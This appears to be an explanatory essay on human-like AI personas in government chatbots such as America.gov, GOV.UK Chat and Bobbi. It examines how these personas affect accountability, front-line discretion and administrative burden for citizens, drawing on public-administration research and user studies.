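# Human-like AI agents in government and the accountability of public decisions

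## What is an AI persona in government, and what is accountability?

A government agent is an AI system that a public body uses to inform citizens, handle their cases or act on their behalf. Most in use today are chatbots. A citizen types a question about a passport, a tax or a benefit, and a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue it) writes a reply. Governments often give these systems a persona: a name, face, voice, gender, tone and claimed role, such as "assistant". The persona makes the exchange feel like a conversation with a person. Psychologists use "anthropomorphism" to mean attributing feelings, intentions and other human traits to a machine, while designers use it to mean the cues that encourage people to do so.

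Suppose a man nearing retirement asks a friendly assistant with a first name whether he qualifies for a supplement to his pension. The reply is warm and clear but wrong, so he does not apply. A year later, a neighbour tells him that he should have. The assistant cannot answer for the lost money, since it has no post to lose, no budget to pay from and no duty to appear before anyone. That leaves the department whose rules the reply misstated, the digital agency that runs the assistant, the contractor that built it and the company that trained the model. The man has dealt with none of them directly, only with the named assistant. It is an open question whether the name helped him pursue his pension or made it harder for him to reach the office that owes him an explanation.

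### The parts of a persona

A persona is a set of separate design choices. Some are part of the interface, the screen or phone line the citizen uses, and ordinary software displays them whatever the model does. Others are part of the system prompt, which is a block of instructions the operator writes. The software puts these instructions before the citizen's message, and the model produces its reply from the two texts together. For example, the same model writes cheerful replies when the system prompt says it is a cheerful helper at the tax office, and writes differently when someone deletes that line.

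The name is the easiest part of a persona to create. A designer types it at the top of the chat window and adds a line to the system prompt so that the model gives the same name when a citizen asks. Some names suggest a person more than others. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has a product name, while Bobbi, an assistant that British police forces use, has a first name that echoes "bobby", the old nickname for a police officer.

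When the British designers moved GOV.UK Chat from the web to a phone app, they removed the avatar, a picture beside each message, to save space on the small screen. They used colour and contrast to distinguish the two sides of the conversation, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Because the reason was space, the change doesn't show that they thought a face was misleading.

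The word "voice" covers two functions, speech recognition and speech output. America.gov, the US federal government's AI website, accepts spoken questions in English, Spanish and French, as Oberoi (2026) noted in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, but speech recognition doesn't give the system a character. A persona acquires a voice when software reads the replies aloud, and somebody then has to choose a pitch, an accent and a pace. Gender has no separate setting, so citizens infer it from the name, the picture and the voice. They take "Emma" to be female at once, while "Alex" or "Jamie" leaves the gender unclear until they see a picture or hear a voice.

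The model produces first-person speech, either by default or because it has been instructed to. In *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, written for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) described trying one of America.gov's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future. The reply began, "I cannot give investment, tax, or legal advice". The website's fixed text instead says, "The more specific you get, the better we answer". That "we" refers, if vaguely, to an organisation with staff and an address. The "I" in the reply gives the impression that a person considered the request and refused it, although it refers to nobody.

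Expressed empathy is also a matter of wording, so an operator can increase or reduce it. The British team instructs its model to write in the plain house style of the government website. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the model also sorts incoming messages by intent, so that a greeting such as "Hi, how are you?" is handled differently from a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. One of the team's sample users has just had a baby and asks how the government can help. An operator can instruct the model to open its reply with congratulations or with the rules on childcare, without changing what the user is entitled to.

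The last part is the claimed role, and here governments differ most. Political Wire's *AI Tool Attempts to Streamline Government Services* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which America.gov's developers promise a "concierge" to the federal government. According to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the home page opens with "Hello, America. Whatever you need from government, start here". A concierge arranges things for people, but at launch America.gov could only explain how to arrange them. The British government claims less for its chatbot. The Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) lists it as "a new experimental AI tool", and before first use three screens explain what it covers, warn that AI makes mistakes and describe what happens to the conversation data. Users had told the designers that the chatbot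 felt more capable than they expected from a government, and the designers did not want its look to overstate what it could do. Albania took the claimed role furthest in 2025, when its government gave the chatbot Diella the title of minister.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" is often little more than praise, and it makes it possible to check whether accountability exists. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) or, less formally,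 the press. Publishing a document does not amount to accountability if no particular person or body can question its author about it.

The actor need not be a single official. Bovens discusses what political theorists call the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that no single one seems responsible for the result. A forum can deal with this by holding the whole organisation, or the person at its head, to account. A persona complicates this because it looks like an individual but cannot be held to account as one. Software can generate text in the form of an explanation, but it has no duty to explain and cannot face consequences.

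Accountability begins with an explanation, which is owed to the citizen. He has to know that something went wrong and be able to show what the system told him. America.gov makes the second part difficult because it doesn't ask users to create an account or identify themselves. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that no official can later look up the exchange under his name. Asking again may not help either, because the answer can change. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, tracked the site's answers over its first two days. On launch day the chatbot stated that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, contradicting President Trump's long-standing claims. Around 9:15 the next morning, it refused to give Lotz "political commentary", while a colleague in Arkansas still got the Biden answer. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the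 first day's answer again. If the same thing happened with a question about a pension supplement, the citizen's only proof of what he was told would be a screenshot.

A citizen can question an answer through a helpline, a contact form or a formal complaint, or by asking the chatbot itself. The chatbot is likely to reply fluently, but a model's account of why it wrote a sentence is not the department's account. Lotz asked both the chatbot and the government. The chatbot replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions". The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal agency that operates the site, did not immediately respond to a request about its guardrails, the rules and filters that block certain questions or answers. The White House sent a general promise of updates. Outside experts could therefore only suggest possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal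 technology official, suggested chance when a question is close to what the model treats as too political, differences between the two models behind the site, and stored answers up to two hours old. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, also thought chance could explain the change, but added that the guardrails might be skewing answers towards what the president or his party wants. This was one day's reporting, on politically charged facts rather than benefits, and the GSA may have explained itself later. Still, a national news outlet, which has much more leverage than a pensioner, could not find out that day why the government's chatbot had changed its answer.

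At the judgment stage, a citizen usually brings the case and someone else decides it, such as an internal reviewer, an ombudsman or a tribunal. Citizens also judge as voters, but rarely on something as small as a chatbot's answer. To bring a case, a citizen must name a respondent, and the name of an AI persona, such as "Bobbi", is not enough.

Consequences can fall on the actor, as a reprimand, a budget cut or an order to change the system. They can also include redress for the citizen, which means correcting a wrong decision or compensating for it. One can easily happen without the other. For example, an agency can rewrite its system prompt overnight so that the next person gets the right answer, but pay nothing to the man who lost a year of his supplement.

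### Four levels of delegation

How much this matters depends on what a government has delegated to the system. The least it can delegate is providing general information, as it does with GOV.UK Chat. Software searches official guidance for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer with links to the source. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) states that the service "does not attempt to provide advice".

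Advice on a person's case goes further, because the system applies the rules to that person's facts. California has a modest example. The California Governor's Office (2026) announced that the state's personnel department would use the engine behind AskCA, the state's digital assistant, on its jobs website from 30 September to help applicants see how their experience matches state job classifications.

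In a transaction, the system does something on the citizen's behalf, such as filing a form. In *The new era of public sector service is about building trust*, Collins describes how a citizen can ask for a passport renewal through Bürokratt, a network of agents that Estonia is piloting, and the agent arranges it with the border authority. Collins heads the government business of Salesforce, which sells such agents, so the description may overstate what the system does in daily practice.

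The highest level is the administrative decision, a public body's ruling on a person's rights or duties. Australia's Robodebt scheme reached this level without a language model or persona. It calculated welfare debts from tax data and sent people letters demanding repayment, with little human checking.

These levels overlap. The British government's press release for GOV.UK Chat, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, lists questions the tool is meant to handle, including "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" and how much tax a first-time buyer will pay on a home. The first half of the pension question calls for information, but the second calls for advice on an individual case, which the service does not give, so the tool points to an official calculator or eligibility checker. America.gov invites users to include their dates, state and circumstances, which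 also moves an information service towards advice. At the transaction level, Collins describes an agent that is given the goal of processing a permit renewal, checks the application against the regulations and executes the transaction. If the agent grants the permit on the basis of that check, it has also made a decision.

A persona matters more as the assistant moves from general information to advice, transactions and decisions. When it gives general information, the citizen can follow the link in the answer to check whether it got the rule right. Advice is harder to check because it applies the rule to the citizen's own age and income, and no published page contains the result. In a transaction, a mistake may already be in the state's records by the time the citizen reads "I've sent that off for you". When the message is a decision, such as "I have refused your claim", the citizen needs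 to know which authority refused it and on what grounds. The persona's first name, which is only decoration on an information service, then appears where the name of the responsible office should be.

However, formal rights tend to be strongest where a public body makes a decision, because a refusal usually comes with reasons and some way to appeal. Someone who gets a wrong answer from an information service often has nothing to appeal against. The man with the pension supplement, for example, never received a decision because he did not apply.

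### Systems in use in 2026

Governments gave chatbots names and faces well before language models could hold a conversation. Emma at the US immigration service, Alex at the Australian Taxation Office and Singapore's Ask Jamie matched citizens' questions with answers that staff had prepared. Legal scholars later compared Emma's answers with the law. By Collins's count, Ask Jamie alone has handled over 15 million queries across 80 government websites. A language model writes a new answer each time, so no official has read the answer before the citizen receives it.

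The most ambitious of the new systems is America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026. It has no human first name, but it has a persona because it greets users, calls itself "I" and acts as a concierge. Its makers advertise it as 29,000 websites turned into one. Citizens can ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, or upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means. The system can talk them through an application but cannot file it. Its operators promise that by early 2027 the site will offer forms, applications and renewals in one place, including Medicare enrolment and passport applications.

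New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) reported that President Trump also signed an order on launch day directing all agencies to integrate their websites with it. By mid-November, the Department of Veterans Affairs was working with America.gov on how AI tools interact with the department's own site and planned further releases in the new year, according to Dille (2026), in *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration*.

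The GSA operates America.gov, and the National Design Studio, a White House team, built it. The site uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, though Scribner found that it does not prominently identify these models. The answers come from pages that the agencies write. Someone who gets a wrong answer about Medicare could therefore complain to any of five organizations, but the site clearly identifies only the GSA, in its statement of who operates it.

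GOV.UK Chat is a smaller project. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and later ran two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions and the team measured accuracy, speed, safety and user trust (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The government quietly released the chatbot in its phone app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had used it, mostly to ask about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, and they have to opt in to the chatbot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). Fewer than 2% of them had therefore tried it. One automatic filter blocks unsuitable questions before they reach the model, and a second checks the answer before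 the citizen sees it. Helplines stay open alongside the chatbot, which still only gave information when its designers described it in August. The developers plan experiments with "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks in several steps.

Bobbi has the most human name of the current group and already does slightly more than provide information. It answers common questions for three British police forces around the clock and helps people log cases themselves. Collins reports that in its first week Bobbi resolved 82% of incoming queries without passing them to a human officer. This figure comes from the vendor and covers only one week. It also seems to count a query as resolved whenever no officer had to take over, so a caller who left with a wrong answer would count as a success.

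Singapore, the home of Ask Jamie, began testing a new chatbot in August 2026 to make official information easier to find. It also belongs at the level of general information. The two agencies behind it, GovTech Singapore and the Public Service Division, told the public that it does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with people (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026).

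## What changes when a chatbot replaces the official at the counter?

Singapore's new chatbot does not replace human officers, who do more than pass on information. Suppose a woman has until 1 March to return the form that renews her housing benefit. She goes into hospital in mid-February, comes home on 10 March and finds that the benefit has stopped. A clerk at a counter can read her discharge letter, decide that she had a good reason and accept the form late. An official's freedom to choose among lawful ways of treating a case is called discretion. Computers began to change who has that freedom about sixty years ago, long before chatbots had human names.

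### Why front-line staff have discretion

The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He called teachers, police officers, lower-court judges and welfare workers street-level bureaucrats because they deal with citizens directly and have wide freedom in handing out benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines, added together, are the policy. A parliament can vote for a benefit, but what a claimant gets depends on how the welfare office handles her claim.

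Part of his explanation is that street-level bureaucrats train to respond to individuals but have too many cases and too little time, so they sort people into types and develop shortcuts. At best these routines are reasonably fair, and at worst they turn into favouritism and stereotyping. Managers often disapprove of the shortcuts, although the agency could not get through its work without them.

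The rules don't settle an official's decisions either. In most American welfare departments of the time, the regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones consistently and had to choose among the rest. Writing more rules can therefore leave an official with as much choice as before. Lipsky also didn't think a society would want to remove that choice altogether, because many situations are too complicated to script and people want public bodies to make allowances for special circumstances as well as to be impartial.

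He also noticed that people put up with routine treatment from a telephone company whose staff know nothing about them. They find it much harder to accept from "someone to whom one is directly talking", because they expect that person to listen with some sympathy. Discretion strengthens this expectation, since a clerk who has a choice might decide in the citizen's favour.

Lipsky did not romanticise front-line work. A claimant who insists on her rights risks annoying the person who decides her case, and some front-line jobs, such as processing gun permits, involve little discretion anyway. Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that he saw discretion mainly as a way for officials to cope with dilemmas, and less as a way to act on their own values. If that is right, the dilemmas remain when a chatbot replaces the official, and somebody else has to settle them, probably earlier and without meeting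 the claimant.

### From the counter to the software

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced where the choices went in two large Dutch operations, student grants and speeding fines. (Bovens is the scholar whose definition of accountability appears above.)

The grants department was once a street-level bureaucracy, where officials judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. This left room for both attentiveness and prejudice. Officials knew most of their students, who came back each year, and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw students arrive by car and concluded that they could pay for their own education.

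The department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first the computers only stored records and printed decisions, but automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. A template for decision letters, for example, requires fixed categories of decision, which in turn require fixed items of data. By the early 1980s, the official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Form processors replaced the officials who had allocated grants, and the computer made and printed each decision without their judgment. A person considered an application only if the student formally objected.

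Another reorganisation, around 1996, started the move to a system-level bureaucracy. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency got other data, such as income, from the tax authorities. The remaining staff built and maintained the systems, managed production, or worked at the "interfaces": the help desk, the information office and the legal team for complaints and objections.

The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could ask whether the driver had a reason to speed. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. Even if a driver could prove that a traffic sign had been missing, the prosecutor could no longer reduce the amount. The new collection agency at first left its telephone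 number off the penalty notice because it did not want the public to contact it.

Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that system-level bureaucracy has an advantage, since software doesn't notice things an official might, such as whether an applicant came by car. But the choices had moved to designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decided what a vague term in the law would mean in code. The grants agency's designers, for example, built one interpretation of the travel-expenses rules into their algorithm, and the administrative court rejected it. A misreading in the software affects everyone the rule applies to, not only the people one clerk serves.

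Designers also exercise a different kind of discretion. A clerk applies a general rule to a person, but a designer in effect writes the rule, usually without a vote or a public debate. Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted parliaments to review such systems and citizens to be able to read the decision trees. They also recommended hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm does not cover. They accepted that a large welfare state could no longer account for each decision individually.

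In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) observed that the people who build the systems have become the new street-level bureaucrats "although they never see an individual case". In 2014, computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The argument is limited to mass decisions of this kind, where the law has an if/then form that a programmer can copy, and doesn't cover schools or social work.

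### Less discretion, or discretion somewhere else?

Some dispute that front-line staff lost so much. *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (Buffat, 2015) distinguishes a "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or abolishes front-line discretion, from an "enablement thesis", that it gives front-line workers new resources to act with. For example, an official who can see a claimant's whole history on a screen may find grounds for an exception that they would have missed in a paper file.

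There is evidence that officials keep some discretion when their work is automated. Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and his co-authors, found that Dutch officials in automated agencies still had some freedom of choice, but that it had become hidden. For instance, an official can enter a claimant's circumstances in a way that makes the computer produce the result he wants. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that front-line workers used a digital tool only in part and favoured their traditional relationship with clients. For *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Busch (2019) interviewed judges, tax caseworkers and policymakers in Norway and then surveyed 125 street-level bureaucrats. Professional identity best explained how important they thought discretion was, ahead of the complexity of their decisions. The survey was small, covered one country and measured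 only attitudes, but it helps explain why staff work around software. Northcott's (2025) systematic review, *Automating street-level discretion*, finds that the overall effect remains unclear.

Researchers may disagree partly because they study different settings. Curtailment describes Dutch speeding fines well, since no official is involved unless the driver appeals, while enablement fits offices where a person still handles the case. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), a mainly conceptual paper, argues that AI redistributes discretion among institutional levels, professional roles and dealings with citizens. This seems closer to the truth than either thesis alone, though it matters a great deal to a claimant whether she can reach the person who now has the discretion.

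Redistribution also helps some claimants and harms others. In *Digital discretion* (2018), Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles on computerised routines that influence or replace officials' judgment, and suggested that such routines can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. A claimant with an ordinary case gains because she gets what the law gives everyone else, whatever the clerk thinks of her, but the woman who was in hospital needed somebody to look at her circumstances and so loses out.

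Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, asked which tasks an agency should hand over to AI. They define artificial discretion as the use of AI to augment or automate the discretion of administrators, and they compare it with real human discretion, which is subject to tiredness, bias and corruption. They advise automating tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets, and using AI as support where the work is less structured or good outcomes are harder to define. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what level of discretion human officials start to do better, and they list weaker transparency and accountability among the possible drawbacks.

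The missed deadline shows how hard it is to sort tasks in this way. Comparing the date on a form with 1 March takes no discretion, but deciding whether a hospital stay excuses the delay takes a good deal. An agency that classifies the whole task as a "date check" will automate it and lose that judgment without having decided to. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) similarly warns that if governments adopt language models mainly to save money, agencies may get better at controlling access for people who are plainly eligible while overlooking those who fall into gaps in the policy.

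### The look of a caseworker

In a system-level bureaucracy, a citizen with a question still reached a person at the help desk. Chatbots now handle much of that conversation. *Public Encounters and Government Chatbots* (Alishani, Homburg and Velsberg, 2025) describes them as systems that mimic face-to-face interaction and adjust their language to the way each citizen communicates. The article explores early experience and gaps in knowledge, so it is better evidence of what chatbots imitate than of how they affect citizens. Drawing on earlier research, a companion article, *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025), places discretion in the back office, where information specialists and subject experts keep adjusting the language models and workflows. Any interpreting or bending of a rule happens there, away from the conversation with the citizen.

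A persona, then, makes a chatbot look like a caseworker without giving it a caseworker's ability to bend a rule, take a case to a superior or answer for the result. The name of Estonia's assistant, Bürokratt, is a play on the word "bureaucrat", as GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'* explains. People don't expect sympathy from a web form, but a named assistant that replies in the first person may well revive the expectation that Lipsky described, even though nobody is there to exercise discretion.

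A chatbot that understands a complaint may also have no way to record it. In 2023 Atlanta introduced a chatbot for non-emergency requests such as potholes and missed rubbish collections. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, analysed 144 comments from its users and interviewed 16 people. One user had to call a sidewalk problem a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. The software matched keywords, and a modern language model would probably have understood the complaint. But if the city's case system had no category for sidewalks, understanding the complaint would not have created one. A human operator could at least have chosen the nearest category and added a note.

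Two of the missing powers depend on how the agency designs its assistant. It could let the assistant extend any deadline by thirty days on proof of a hospital stay, or have it transfer every such case to an official with authority to decide. The agency cannot delegate answerability in the same way. The ethicist Sven Nyholm concluded from this, in a BBC interview quoted by the Estonian Canadian newspaper Eesti Elu, that public administration "requires human beings". That goes a little too far if he means that every conversation needs a human being. An organisation can answer for its software as long as the citizen can find the organisation and somebody there has the power to put things right.

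### One missed deadline, four arrangements

Suppose the law ends housing benefit when a form arrives late, unless the claimant had "good reason", but does not define that term.

At a street-level office, the woman puts her discharge letter on the counter. The clerk can accept it as a good reason, or refuse because the queue is long or her tone annoys him. If he refuses, she can ask why, and he has to answer her in person. She can also ask for his supervisor, who may have to sign the decision and can overrule him. After that, she can file a formal objection and go to court. The drawback of this arrangement is that another claimant with the same letter may do better or worse at the next window.

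In a screen-level office, the official types in the date the form arrived and the computer proposes ending the benefit. He may still be able to reject the proposal. If he can't, he may enter an earlier date, which helps the claimant but hides the exception from anyone who might later want to check it. She can ask him why the computer proposed ending her benefit, but he probably doesn't know why the screen has no box for hospital stays. His manager is best placed to ask for a new box, but may never hear about her because he watches the number of cases the office completes.

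In a system-level bureaucracy, the software compares two dates, stops the payment and sends a letter without anyone typing anything. Australia's Robodebt software sent out its debt notices in much the same way. Only a designer could have made the exception in advance, for instance by adding a question about illness to the online form or by holding back late renewals for an official to read. The designer did not know that this woman would fall ill and will not hear that she did. The help desk can explain the letter but can't change it. An official with power over the case sees it only if she objects, and if objections have a deadline, she may have missed that too. If Parliament learns that the software ignores hospital stays, it can ask the minister why.

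Now the agency puts a friendly assistant in front of the same software. The woman types that she has been in hospital. The assistant replies that it is very sorry to hear this, that it hopes she is recovering, and that unfortunately the deadline has passed. The same people can make an exception as before, either the designers in advance or an official after an objection. If the assistant only gives information, it cannot see her file. If it gives advice, it may add that a hospital stay probably counts as a good reason, but her payments do not restart. An assistant that carries out transactions could lodge the objection for her, which would help someone just out of hospital and is more than many clerks would have done. If the agency has also delegated the decision, the assistant can restore the benefit, but only within limits that the agency has set.

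If she asks the assistant why it will not make an exception, she gets a courteous reply, but nobody has considered her case. A hand-off helps only if it leads to an official who can apply the "good reason" rule, because a help desk without that power would give her the same answer. The danger of the human-like persona is that she takes its apology for a decision by someone who considered her case. She has told her story, received sympathy and heard that nothing can be done, just as she would have if a clerk had considered her case and turned her down. The letter from the system-level bureaucracy was colder, but it was unlikely to make her think that anyone had listened to her.

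### Discretion in the wording

A good reply is that a language model does exercise discretion, though not over payments. The assistant could have opened with the "good reason" rule and told the woman how to use it, put the rule in the last line after three paragraphs about deadlines, or left it out. Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* that AI systems in public administration are often more like street-level bureaucrats than neutral tools, and that they often act as indifferent bureaucrats.

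Lipsky's own work supports the comparison. He observed that welfare workers seldom tell people outright not to apply, yet welfare offices still put people off, and to explain this he wanted to know what the workers did all day. Whether a claimant goes on can depend on the order in which somebody explains the options and whether they mention an exception at all. She can lose the benefit if a chatbot never mentions the "good reason" rule, just as she can if a clerk doesn't mention it.

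The claim that a persona has no caseworker's powers holds only for the formal powers to grant, to escalate and to answer. A chatbot still has a great deal of influence over what citizens know and attempt, and this influence differs from an official's discretion in ways that make it harder to hold anyone to account. One difference is that officials vary. Bovens and Zouridis remarked that the old offices mixed people who cared about the individual with people who applied the rules mechanically, so a claimant who met one of the latter could hope for better luck another day. Vredenburgh worries that AI brings a problematic uniformity of moral outlook into an agency. If one model answers for the whole housing department and tends to leave out the "good reason" rule, claimants cannot turn to a more sympathetic official instead.

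Who writes the answers has also changed. Apolitical's *Bürokratt* describes Estonia's move from chatbots with fixed answers, like Emma and Ask Jamie, towards large language models. With a fixed answer, an agency could find out who had written it and ask them why the exception was missing. When a model composes the reply, the omission may come from the system prompt, the company's training of the model, a search that failed to find the right page, or chance. A clerk's omission was no easier to prove, since he rarely left a record of what he hadn't said. A chatbot's operator can keep records, and can also ask it the hospital question a thousand times and count how often the answer includes the exception. Until the operator does this, the department may not know that its chatbot leaves the exception out often enough to amount to a policy.

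## Do human-like chatbots help people use public services?

Having to find out about an exception like the "good reason" rule is part of the administrative burden on people who use public services. The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use this term for the effort and distress people face in getting what the state owes them. *Administrative Burden* (2018), their book on the subject, divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

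Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. The man who missed his pension supplement never got past this stage. Compliance costs are the work of meeting the agency's demands, such as filling in forms, collecting documents and attending interviews. Psychological costs include the shame of asking for help, the stress of waiting for an answer and the feeling of having lost control of one's affairs. Herd and Moynihan argue that these costs are often a political choice, since a government can use a long form to keep claims down without holding a vote on cutting the benefit. The costs also fall unevenly, because the people who most need a benefit tend to have the least time, health and money to pursue it.

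A chatbot can reduce learning costs by finding the right rule, and one that carries out transactions can reduce compliance costs by filling in the form. Neither task requires a name or a face. A persona could help mainly with psychological costs, for example if someone embarrassed about a debt finds it easier to ask "Emma" than a clerk. It might also reduce learning costs indirectly, because people who feel at ease may ask questions they would otherwise not ask. But it doesn't change which documents the agency requires or when they are due. It may even add to psychological costs if a claimant tells her story to a sympathetic-sounding chatbot and then has to repeat it to an official.

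To measure what a persona does, researchers need to compare a plain chatbot with the same chatbot plus a name and a face. If they compare a chatbot that has a persona with a web page, they cannot tell whether any difference comes from the persona or from having a chatbot at all. They also need to measure separately whether people like the chatbot, understand the rules and send the form, because someone can enjoy a chatbot and mean to use it again but misread a rule, or understand the rule and never send the form.

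### A chatbot next to a web page

In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company that tests public policies, published an online experiment it had run with the innovation charity Nesta. Just over 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to answer questions about two everyday problems, a rent dispute and a constipated child. A control group had only the pages, while everyone else also had one of four chatbots. All four used an OpenAI language model instructed to answer from the relevant page. The basic version sat in the bottom right corner of the screen. Another looked similar but had a cartoon character and an invitation to "Ask Arthur". The other two filled the top of the page, and one of them began with an explanation of how it worked and the limits of AI advice.

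Support for the government using AI to help citizens find information and solve problems averaged 75% in the groups with access to a chatbot, against 63% in the control group. Trust in AI generally was also higher among people with access, at 63% against 56%, whether or not they had used the chatbot. They reported finding the task easier, but they took longer and answered the questions slightly less accurately than the control group.

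BIT checked the conversations and found that the chatbots had not given wrong information. Its best guess is that the chatbots distracted people from a short, clear page that already contained the answer. If so, a better language model would not have helped much. BIT thought a chatbot might help more with a harder task, such as working out whether a family qualifies for help with childcare. That task is closer to the problem of people not claiming benefits because it is hard to find out what they qualify for.

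Only about 40% of the people who had a chatbot used it, or 50% for the versions that filled the top of the page. The average for the chatbot groups therefore includes a majority who only read the page. If the chatbot had no effect on them, its effect on users was about two and a half times the difference between the groups with and without a chatbot. But it may have distracted people who didn't use it, in which case the difference shouldn't be scaled up this way.

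Comparing Arthur with the basic chatbot could isolate the effect of a persona, since the two differed in little else. But BIT reported accuracy for all four chatbot versions combined, so its result is evidence about the effect of having a chatbot and doesn't show what Arthur's persona contributed. The experiment does show that people can find a task easier while doing it worse, which is a reason to distrust satisfaction scores. Overreliance can also begin this way.

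### What the name and face add

In *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox*, researchers varied how human-like the interface was. They gave a representative sample of 1,048 people a short description of an imagined situation and asked whether they would download an app to deal with an AI-driven public service. Neither a more human-like interface nor the amount of personal information they would have to share made a detectable difference to their willingness. This is fairly good evidence that a human-like look does not draw people to a service they have only read about, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once they start using one.

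*Citizen preferences and government chatbot social characteristics* (2023), an experiment in China, seems to show the opposite. In it, 371 people on a crowdsourcing platform chose between conversations in which a government chatbot had different social traits. Emotional intelligence increased their preference for a chatbot the most, followed by proactivity. Conscientiousness also increased it, but "identity consistency" reduced it. These results are compatible with the app results if people care how a chatbot responds to them but don't much mind whether it looks like a person. The respondents also had no claims at stake, so their choices had no consequences for them.

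*Enhancing citizen experience with anthropomorphic chatbots in public services* (2025) likewise treats avatar style and politeness as separate design choices within a persona. It starts from citizens' low acceptance of government chatbots, which it attributes partly to a possible lack of human touch. However, it studies how citizens experience the exchange, and someone can be treated politely and still get the wrong form.

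About 100 Norwegian municipalities offer a chatbot called Kommune-Kari, which has a common woman's name, a female cartoon face and a chatty style. When one user searched for sports clubs, it replied that football is fun and added a football emoji. Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen analysed 2,663 of its conversations from six municipalities and interviewed 16 users and 18 municipal staff for *The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots*. All 16 users said the human-like features had little or no effect on how they used the chatbot, though some enjoyed them.

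What users said about themselves fits what people typed. The median opening message was 19 characters long, about the length of "Where is covid test". In 77% of conversations the user sent a single message, and only 5% contained the greetings or personal pronouns that people use with each other. The staff were a little more hopeful about the persona. Three of the 18 thought a conversational format made it easier for citizens to get in touch, and four thought it made the service feel more personal and so more attractive. The study didn't test a version of Kari without the face and name, so we can't tell whether they were right. One of the study's three authors also worked for Prokom, which supplies the chatbot.

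*Chatbots as Part of Digital Government Service Provision*, by Abbas, Følstad and Bjørkli, reports on earlier interviews with 15 users of the same chatbot. Some found its informal style and human-like picture engaging, while others were critical of them. Usefulness, ease of use and trust mattered more to whether people intended to use it again. One user asked when the council would collect paper from their address and wanted to be told the day, but got a link to the collection calendar.

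Atlanta's users had similar priorities. Most of those whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed took an active interest in civic affairs, and they wanted the city's chatbot for non-emergency requests to remain recognisable as a machine. "I appreciate that it's a computer", one said, adding that anyone who wanted something more human could phone. Another resident, tired of stepping over scooters on the sidewalk, did want sympathy, but from a person who would see her photograph and be appalled on her behalf. She did not think software could do that, and a warmer script would hardly have persuaded her. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could instead tell people how many neighbours have reported the same problem, so that they know others share their complaint.

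The interviews are evidence against the assumption that people who miss dealing with a person will be satisfied with a human-like chatbot, but they do not measure how common the interviewees' views are in Atlanta or elsewhere.

### From intention to a completed claim

Much of the research measures only whether people intend to use a chatbot. Alishani and Homburg ran one of the more careful such studies in Estonia in the summer of 2024, with 1,058 respondents from a market research panel. Each person read two vignettes, first about someone using a chatbot to find out how to renew a passport, and then about someone using one to get medical help and book an appointment. The vignettes called the chatbot a "virtual assistant" so that people would not answer from their general opinion of AI.

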